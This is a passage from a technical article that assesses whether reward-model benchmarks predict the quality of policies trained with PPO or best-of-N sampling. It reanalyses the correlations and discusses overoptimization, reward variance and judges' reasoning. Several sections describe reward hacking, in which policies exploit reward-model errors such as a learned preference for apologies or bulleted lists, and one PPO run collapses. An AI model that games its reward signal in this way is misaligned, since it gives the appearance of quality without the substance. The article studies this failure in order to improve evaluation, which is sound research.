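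Training data had a smaller effect. A reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT but trained only on Skywork data led to a score of 58.5, 1.0 to 1.8 points below those of its two counterparts trained on Tulu data. Malik and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the prompts used for the reward model and those used in PPO. Another possible cause is that the Tulu data includes responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, so reward models trained on it had already been exposed to this policy's writing. That exposure can't fully explain the lineage effect, because the Llama-based reward models did badly even when trained on Tulu data.

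This evidence comes from five mismatched reward models and one policy. Every reward model had to use the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the policy, because mixing tokenizers complicates PPO. The study therefore has no PPO runs with reward models built on Qwen or Gemma, and the loss could differ in size for them.

Best-of-N showed no such penalty. The three Llama-based reward models had the top three best-of-16 results among the 17 models, even though the responses came from the same Tulu model.

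#### Copying the recipe

Because of these results, Malik and colleagues advise PPO users to copy a high-scoring reward model's recipe. A developer would use the same preference data and training settings, start from the policy's own base model, and check that the data covers the prompts used in training. The top scorer was trained on the combined data for one epoch at a particular learning rate. This recipe led to 54.5 when applied to Llama Instruct and 60.4 when applied to Tulu 3 8B SFT.

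Following the advice can prevent a large loss, but this isn't evidence that the benchmark can be used to pick the best recipe. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 and was trained on Tulu data alone at a much higher learning rate.

### Four correlations from the same 17 runs

Does RewardBench 2 predict PPO results? The answer depends on which of the 17 reward models go into the calculation. These correlations and intervals follow from the numbers in the previous table:

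| Reward models included | Number | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| All except the three deliberately bad ones | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| Tulu lineage and matching prompts, including the bad ones | 12 | 0.88 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| The nine decent ones among these | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |

Removing three of the 17 reward models turns a strong positive correlation between benchmark and policy scores into an equally strong negative one. Most of the positive correlation comes from a single model. This model has the lowest benchmark score, 6.1 against an average of 56.6, and its policy scores 38.0 against an average of 57.1. It contributes (6.1 − 56.6) × (38.0 − 57.1), or about 966, to the numerator of the correlation formula, which totals 1,118 for all 17 models. Without this model, the correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.21.

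Spearman's correlation for all 17 is −0.04, because it uses only the models' ranks and ignores how far behind the last one is. When the two kinds of correlation differ this much, the cause is usually a few extreme points, which a plot will show.

The first two intervals in the table don't overlap, although both are arithmetically correct. The formula assumes that the reward models are a random sample from some population, and it measures only the variation that comes from random sampling. In practice researchers choose the models, and no interval of this kind accounts for how they choose them.

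Each correlation is relevant to a different decision:

- A team that trains its own reward models from its policy's lineage wants to know whether the benchmark would expose a failed training run. The 0.88 suggests that it would.
- A team with several decent reward models from that lineage wants to know which is best. The −0.26 gives no reason to pick the highest scorer, and the interval is too wide to say much more.
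- A team downloading a finished reward model, without checking its lineage, would be choosing from something like the group of 14. There, the highest scorers were the worst choices.

The narrower range of scores among the nine decent models doesn't fully explain their weak result. A straight line fitted to the 12 reward models from the Tulu lineage with matching prompts rises by 0.30 points of PPO result per benchmark point. It predicts that the highest-scoring of the nine would do about 5.5 points better than the lowest-scoring, but it did 0.4 points worse. The benefit of a better score seems to level off below 50 on RewardBench 2, at least for this policy and these training prompts.

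Other benchmarks are no better at predicting PPO results on the same runs. Among the 14 reward models left after excluding the bad ones, their correlations with PPO results range from −0.81 for the original RewardBench to −0.29 for PPE's human votes. Among the nine decent ones, they range from −0.44 to 0.12. Even real best-of-16 results predict PPO results poorly here, with a correlation of −0.54 across the 14 models. A developer who plans to use PPO therefore can't rely on a best-of-N study instead, however well it is done.

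PPE's results look more encouraging than these, but PPE used DPO on fixed responses, a different policy and human votes. Nine reward models are also too few to show that the two studies disagree. In their synthetic experiment, Wen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than it predicted PPO results.

### Do narrow benchmarks predict better?

Several recent papers report that a specialised benchmark forecasts results in its own area well, though some of the evidence is very thin.

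*Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) validates its benchmark by using six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy. A larger Qwen model then judges how well the answers meet each user's needs.

| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
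| Skywork-V2-1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

With six models and no ties, Spearman's correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / 210$, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 26 for best-of-16 and 22 for PPO, which gives correlations of 0.26 and 0.37. A random ranking would do at least this well about 33% of the time for best-of-16 and 25% for PPO. With six models, the correlation would have to be about 0.89 to reach the usual 5% threshold.

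The paper calls its benchmark a "faithful predictor", partly because two older personalised test sets scored only 0.03 to 0.14. With six models, that difference means little. The paper also emphasises NDCG, a measure that gives most of the weight to the top of the ranking, with values of 0.92 and 0.93. But the version used here averages 0.70 for random rankings of six models, and any ranking with the right model first gets at least 0.90. The high values therefore mostly reflect that the benchmark put InternLM2-7B first, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

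The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, came second in both uses. The researchers address the small sample of six models with confidence intervals of about ±3 points for each model's accuracy, based on roughly a thousand test items per domain. These intervals show that the accuracies are well measured, but not whether a seventh reward model would fit the pattern.

The PPO results are also erratic. The researchers trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and two of the six policies ended up with a lower average rating than the untrained one. The policy trained on Skywork-V2-8B was rated 0.36 for lifestyle questions and 0.02 for questions about society, compared with 0.15 and 0.14 for the untrained policy. Repeating the runs might well change the ranking.

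Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, covers ten cultures. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO on each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on cultural tasks in many languages. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in results, a correlation above 0.77. M-RewardBench, the translated general benchmark, explained less than 10%. Seventeen reward models are enough to make a correlation of that size convincing, but a few very bad ones could have produced much of it, as they did for RewardBench 2. It would be useful to know the correlation among the good ones alone.

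*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, reports a rank correlation of 0.70 between its scores and best-of-N results (p ≈ 0.036), compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2 (p ≈ 0.067). Only the first is statistically significant, though the second is close, and the paper concludes that PRMB is the more reliable predictor. However, the p-values correspond to only nine reward models, so swapping two neighbours in one benchmark's ranking can change its correlation by as much as the difference between the two. The best-of-N results also measured only how closely the selected answers resembled a reference counsellor's reply.

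*ToolRM* has a better design in one respect, because it repeats the best-of-32 study for FC-RewardBench, its test of software tool calls, with six policies. The correlation averaged 0.84 but ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on the policy, so a study with a single policy could have produced a correlation anywhere in that range. The study used 11 reward models, including three that *ToolRM* built for tool calls. If those three were far ahead of the general models on both the benchmark and the tasks, they could account for much of the correlation.

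In all four papers, the people who built the narrow benchmark also chose the downstream tasks, all from the same narrow area. That is the right comparison for a developer working in that area, but it doesn't show that narrow benchmarks are better made. A general benchmark would probably predict results better on a broader set of tasks.

### Comparing reward models in matched pairs

A correlation across reward models combines the effects of all their differences. A tester can instead change one aspect of a reward model, keep the rest the same, and check whether the higher-scoring version also trains the better policy.

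Raychev and colleagues came close to this design. They trained judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to choose the better of two stories. One version of each judge reasoned before choosing, and the other answered immediately. The reasoning version was more accurate on a fixed test set at every size. But when they used the judges to train policies on fresh responses, the version that answered immediately led to the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

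A split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time if each outcome were a coin flip, and the eight settings aren't fully independent. The two versions were also trained differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The ratings come from a larger judge that also answers immediately, and it may share some preferences with the smaller judges of that type. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

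Other papers report similar mismatches. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), two reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, but training with the larger one produced much better policies. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced a better policy than training with an 8-billion-parameter one, even though the larger judge had strong accuracy on a fixed test. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but that a higher score didn't necessarily lead to a better result on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard.

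Each of these comparisons is weak evidence on its own, and researchers are more likely to mention a mismatch than a benchmark that worked as expected. Still, like the RewardBench 2 runs, they indicate that a higher score among decent reward models does not guarantee a better policy after training. A different measure may help. In *R-Align* (2026), a score that also checks a judge's reasons predicted training results far better than accuracy did.

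### What a credible correlation must report

A validation claim should come with enough detail for a reader to recalculate it. Malik and colleagues meet this standard for their PPO runs, which is why anyone can find the four different correlations in their data. The most important items are:

- **The reward models and how the researchers chose them.** The report should list each model's benchmark score, downstream result, base model and training data, and mark any model that was made bad on purpose.
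- **The conditions of use.** These include the policy, the prompts, the algorithm and its settings, the value of N for best-of-N, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
- **A plot and both kinds of correlation.** If Pearson's and Spearman's values differ widely, the report should explain which models cause the difference.
- **The correlation among serious candidates.** A separate figure for the reward models that a developer might realistically choose shows whether the benchmark can do more than reject failures.
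- **An interval based on the number of reward models.** Thousands of test items or votes can't replace it. Related reward models should count as a group.
- **The effect of leaving out each model in turn.** A lineage should also be left out as a whole, since its members may all share the same advantage.
- **Repeated training runs.** Without at least a few, readers can't tell whether a difference of one point between policies means anything.
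- **A direct comparison with other benchmarks.** The tester should calculate an interval for the difference between two correlations on the same reward models. One significant and one non-significant result don't show that the benchmarks differ.
- **A test on new reward models.** This is essential if the researchers picked the metric, the domains or the weights after seeing the downstream results.

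*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a study of how language models misbehave after training, shows why an interval alone isn't enough. For its correlations across models, it reports both a bootstrap interval, calculated by recomputing the correlation many times on resampled data, and the range of values after leaving out each model in turn. For one correlation, the interval excluded zero, but removing a single model could eliminate or even reverse the relationship. The bootstrap resampled each model's training runs but kept the set of models fixed, so it didn't measure how much the result depended on that set.

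## Why accurate reward models can still train poor policies

Two reward models with the same accuracy can train very different policies, because accuracy measures only which of a benchmark's existing responses scores highest. During training, the policy moves towards whatever scores well, the size of the gaps between scores affects how fast it learns, and some of the reward model's errors come up far more often than others.

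### Selecting for overrated responses

Some responses get high scores because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The harder a developer optimises for the score, the more often the policy produces overrated responses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because human labels would have cost too much. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and optimised policies for the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell. If $k$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started, the gold score roughly followed these curves:

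$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = k(\alpha - \beta k), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = k(\alpha - \beta \log k)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gains, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the reward model's errors cancel them. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at $k = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their errors cancelled the gains more slowly.

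Wen and colleagues use a simple model of noise to ask what accuracy should reveal about overoptimisation. A response has true quality $r^*$ and gets the score $r = r^* + z$, where $z$ is noise unrelated to quality. Both are normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. The share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality is

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

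Among responses that score $c$ points above average, true quality is on average only $dc$ points above average.

Wen and colleagues express accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but it has a simple closed form. Take two random responses, and let $U$ be the difference in their true quality and $V$ the difference in their scores. The reward model ranks the pair correctly if $U$ and $V$ have the same sign. Their covariance is $2\sigma_r^2$ and their variances are $2\sigma_r^2$ and $2(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)$, so their correlation is $\sqrt{d}$. We can picture $U$ and $V$ as a random point's positions along two lines that cross at an angle $\theta$, where $\cos\theta = \sqrt{d}$. The signs differ only if the point lies in one of two wedges of angle $\theta$, which happens with probability $2\theta/2\pi = \theta/\pi$. Therefore

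$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\sqrt{d}}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

In this model, best-of-N sampling achieves a share $\sqrt{d}$ of the improvement that a perfect reward model would achieve with the same N.

| Accuracy | $d$ | Share of the possible best-of-N improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

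If real errors behaved like this, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know, because each accuracy corresponds to only one value of $d$. True quality would also never fall, since a higher score would always mean higher quality on average. So, as Gao and colleagues point out, independent normal noise can't explain the decline they observed. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but a policy can keep making answers longer after the extra length stops helping.

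When Wen and colleagues estimated $d$ from best-of-N results, some trained reward models were far from the value that their accuracy implied. How much true quality fell under heavy selection also depended on which model served as the ground truth. It hardly fell when that model was trained on unflipped labels, but when 15% of the labels were flipped, it fell noticeably for nearly every imperfect reward model, including some with similar accuracy.

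The formula also assumes random pairs of responses. Pairs in which one response is obviously better raise accuracy without changing $d$, so the formula can't reliably convert a published RewardBench score into $d$.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a consistent error, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If few responses in a benchmark apologise, this error would barely affect the model's accuracy on it, but a policy trained with the model could learn to apologise in every answer.

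A benchmark can look for such problems with a selection curve, which plots the true quality of the chosen response as N increases. If the curve turns down, the reward model is selecting responses it overrates. The curve has to reach a fairly large N to be useful. Wen and colleagues found that a best-of-5 measure predicted results about as well as accuracy on the same five responses, with a correlation of 0.67 for both best-of-N and PPO. They also tested calibration error, which compares the size of score gaps with how often the higher-scoring response is better. Its correlation with results was only 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

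### Scores that are too close together

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn very slowly even from a reward model that makes no ranking errors. This happens when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to write.

The relevant quantity is reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is the variance of the scores of the policy's own responses:

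$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses. Reward model A scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, while B scores them 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. The order is the same, so the two models are equally accurate, but the variance is 0.085 for A and 0.00025 for B. B may still use a wide range of scores overall, for instance by giving very low scores to gibberish that this policy never writes.

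Low variance slows training because PPO and other policy gradient methods change a response's probability according to how far its score is from the average. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, and the developer takes very small steps with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The expected score then rises at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y) - \bar{r})^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar{r})^2 = \text{Var}[r]$$

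where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average score. The score can't rise faster than the variance allows. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for ordinary language models. The time needed to raise either the score or true quality by a given amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$. With all else equal, this minimum is about seven times longer for B than for A, since the cube root of 0.085/0.00025 is 7.0.

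Multiplying all of B's scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem. It raises the variance but also amplifies the noise from estimating the gradient with a limited number of samples. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling didn't change the overall pattern.

Their main experiment treated the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth and used the small language model Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy and how many from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table shows the six models and ArmoRM, with their scores adjusted to the same overall scale.

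| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
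| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the policy's ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This advantage fades with longer training, as true quality under an imperfect reward model levels off sooner and may decline.

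Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one epoch, while accuracy on UltraFeedback responses had a correlation of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With only six models, the 95% interval for the variance correlation is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy is also partly due to the squeezed model, which nobody would build for real use. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with results.

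High variance does not help if the reward model is inaccurate. Another experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but its poor accuracy kept it from producing the largest gain in true quality. The best reward model also differed between policies. A reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. This might contribute to the lineage effects in RewardBench 2's PPO runs, but checking would require knowing the variance of each reward model's scores on the policy's responses.

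*MMR1* (2025) similarly proves that the expected improvement from a training step has a lower bound that grows with the prompt's reward variance, and uses this result to choose which prompts to train on.

Reward variance is easy to measure and requires no labels. A tester samples perhaps ten responses per prompt from the policy, scores them with each reward model, puts the scores on a common scale and calculates the variance. Reports should always give variance alongside accuracy, because a reward model that assigned random scores could also have high variance.

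Reward variance does not matter for best-of-N sampling because selection depends only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

### Errors that are harmless or even helpful

Accuracy weights every ranking error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that under policy gradient training, an error's effect depends on how often the policy writes the response and how that response's score compares with the policy's average score.

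In their simplest case, each response has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Training changes the logit at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar{r})$$

A response that the policy rarely generates therefore becomes more likely only slowly, however good it is. Suppose the policy generates an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The excellent response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The policy soon generates the mediocre response almost every time, and its updates then become small.

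Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.98, and only the excellent response scores above it, so the policy moves straight towards the excellent response. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

They sort errors into five types:

| Error | Effect on training |
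|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, unless the response is one of the best |
| A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes | Harmless |
| A low score for a mediocre response that is more common than the best one | Can speed up training |
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Can cause reward hacking, where the score rises but quality is poor |
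| A common bad response scores above average but below the best one | Can slow training down |

The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy. The result about mediocre responses also assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about another, but real responses share features. If the mediocre and excellent responses are similar, learning to write one can help with the other, and Shang and colleagues show that the mediocre response isn't necessarily an obstacle in that case.

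The guarantee about rare responses weakens exponentially as training goes on, so it is of little use for long runs. It also doesn't apply to best-of-N, because a rare flaw is likely to turn up if N is large enough.

#### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the theory into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. A reward model passes an item if it ranks the preferred response first, or if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a failure, but if the policy's average is 0.5, harm-aware accuracy counts it as a pass because training will tend to make the rejected response less likely anyway.

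They tested the measure by using 13 reward models to train four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with three runs for each combination. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policies' gains better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually led to results closer to those of the best reward model than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

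The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, so the predictor improved but remained poor. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made the predictions markedly worse, which is direct evidence that relevant items are valuable.

Harm-aware accuracy is also too easy to pass if a benchmark's responses are much worse than the policy's. Nearly all of them will score below the policy's average, even under a poor reward model. The measure therefore needs responses about as good as the policy's own.

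#### Partial credit

The same theory suggests that partial credit can produce a worse policy. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, while the other gave one point only if the response satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier for the policy at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

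However, in some cases where one constraint was much easier than the other, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed. A benchmark therefore can't show whether partial credit is good or bad for training without accounting for what the policy can already do.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes out its reasons, so a tester can check whether they support its verdict. *R-Align* compares two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that score similarly on three benchmarks. The RewardBench 2 scores are higher than usual because the researchers split each item into pairs and left out the Ties subset.

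| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | 74.7 | 74.1 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (%) | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes (%) | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 (%) | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| Spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 (%) | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| Spurious correctness on PPE's human votes (%) | 62.4 | 36.9 |

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with PPO twice, once with Qwen3-14B as the judge and once with RRM-32B. The reward went up in both runs, but performance on mathematics, science, code, instruction following and general tasks kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

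*R-Align* attributes the difference to spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose stated reasons miss the decisive reasons in a reference explanation. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the better response is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list. A judge that prefers it because of the list gets the item right, but a policy trained with that judge could earn the same reward by adding lists without being more sympathetic.

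Training a judge only on correct verdicts can increase spurious correctness, in which the verdict is right but the reasons are not acceptable. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When training also required acceptable reasons, accuracy was 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. On the downstream tasks, policies averaged 53.9 before training, 59.1 after training with the original judge, 59.4 with the judge trained only on verdicts, and 61.7 with the judge also trained on reasons.

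#### How well does checking reasons predict results?

The researchers also calculated a fidelity score, the share of items on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Its correlation with policy results was far higher than that of accuracy. But the published numbers are consistent with a set of only seven judges, and leaving out RRM-32B changes the comparison a lot:

| Correlation with policy results | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE's human votes |
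|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all seven judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score, all seven judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still does better than accuracy, but accuracy no longer looks useless. The remaining six judges are all versions of two Qwen models, and two of them were trained to give reasons like the reference ones. The correlations also imply that the RRM-32B policy averaged about 54.8, slightly above the untrained policy, so the collapse may mostly have erased earlier gains.

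#### Who writes and checks the reasons

Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them. For HelpSteer3, it combined comments from human annotators. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, it was given only which response was preferred and generated an explanation. PPE's voters gave no reasons, so its references are guesses about why they voted as they did. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest spurious correctness of the models tested, at 1.6% to 5.6%, which may be partly because it checked its own reasons against references it had written.

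The researchers compared Gemini 3 Pro's checking with human judgment on 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had reached the right verdict. Gemini's decisions matched the human ones with an F1 score of 0.904, where 1 is perfect and both missed and false approvals lower the score. The agreement is good, but the sample is small and comes from the only benchmark whose references are based on human comments. They also assumed the references were correct, so the comparison doesn't show whether they were.

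Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by starting from reasons that human experts wrote for HelpSteer3. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points, then measured how many of these points a judge mentioned among its five main reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini mentioned almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. For example, one prompt asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters. Both models chose the right response, but o3-mini gave as its reasons the response's emojis and its claim to respect the limit, while o3 cited the excessive length of the other response.

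Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the points humans made. Some of the missed points may reflect reasonable disagreement, since two people can prefer the same response for different reasons. The scores hardly depended on which of two language models did the matching, and model rankings were similar on a creative writing test with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

Neither method shows that the stated reasons caused the verdict. A judge could detect a mistake and not mention it, or decide based on length and then generate a convincing explanation. Changing one feature of a response at a time, as RM-Bench does with style, tests the cause more directly and works for scalar reward models, which don't produce explanations.

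### What a public benchmark can measure

The four measurements differ in whether a benchmark's author can make them once for everyone:

| Measurement | Responses from the user's policy | New labels | Suitable reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection curve | Needed for a curve specific to that policy | A quality grade for every response | All |
| Reward variance | Needed | None | All, if the judge gives scores |
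| Harm-aware accuracy | Needed | None, if the items already have labels | All, if the judge gives scores |
| Check of reasons | Not needed | Reference reasons for every item | Generative only |

Checking reasons fits a fixed public benchmark best, because every tester can reuse the references. But good references take a lot of human work. For their creative writing test, Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 examples and kept only the 207 on which they agreed. A benchmark that does this in every domain will have to include fewer domains or fewer items. Using a language model to write the references preserves breadth but reduces validity.

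A public benchmark can also include selection curves for a few standard policies. PPE already has 32 responses per prompt from a single model, enough for a curve up to N = 32, but only in domains with automatic checks. In other domains, people have to grade the responses. Suppose an author can collect 4,800 grades across six domains. Four responses per prompt would allow 200 prompts per domain, and an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 3 points. Using 16 responses per prompt would reduce that to 50 prompts per domain and double the standard error to about 6 points.

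Measuring reward variance and harm-aware accuracy requires the user's own policy, but this does little to limit the breadth of a single test. Sampling ten responses to each of 2,000 prompts takes 20,000 responses, which the tester can reuse for every reward model. Wen and colleagues needed about 35 million for their best-of-1,280 experiment. The greater loss of breadth is that fewer people can use the results, because they apply to one policy at one stage of training. A benchmark could publish reward variance for several common policies, but a developer whose policy isn't among them would still have to measure it.

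The accounting software company doesn't need reward variance or harm-aware accuracy, because it uses best-of-8 sampling. It can plot a selection curve from N = 1 to N = 8 using the 2,400 graded responses from its validation study, without more labelling. If it later switches to PPO, it should measure reward variance on its training prompts before the first run and again as the assistant's responses change.
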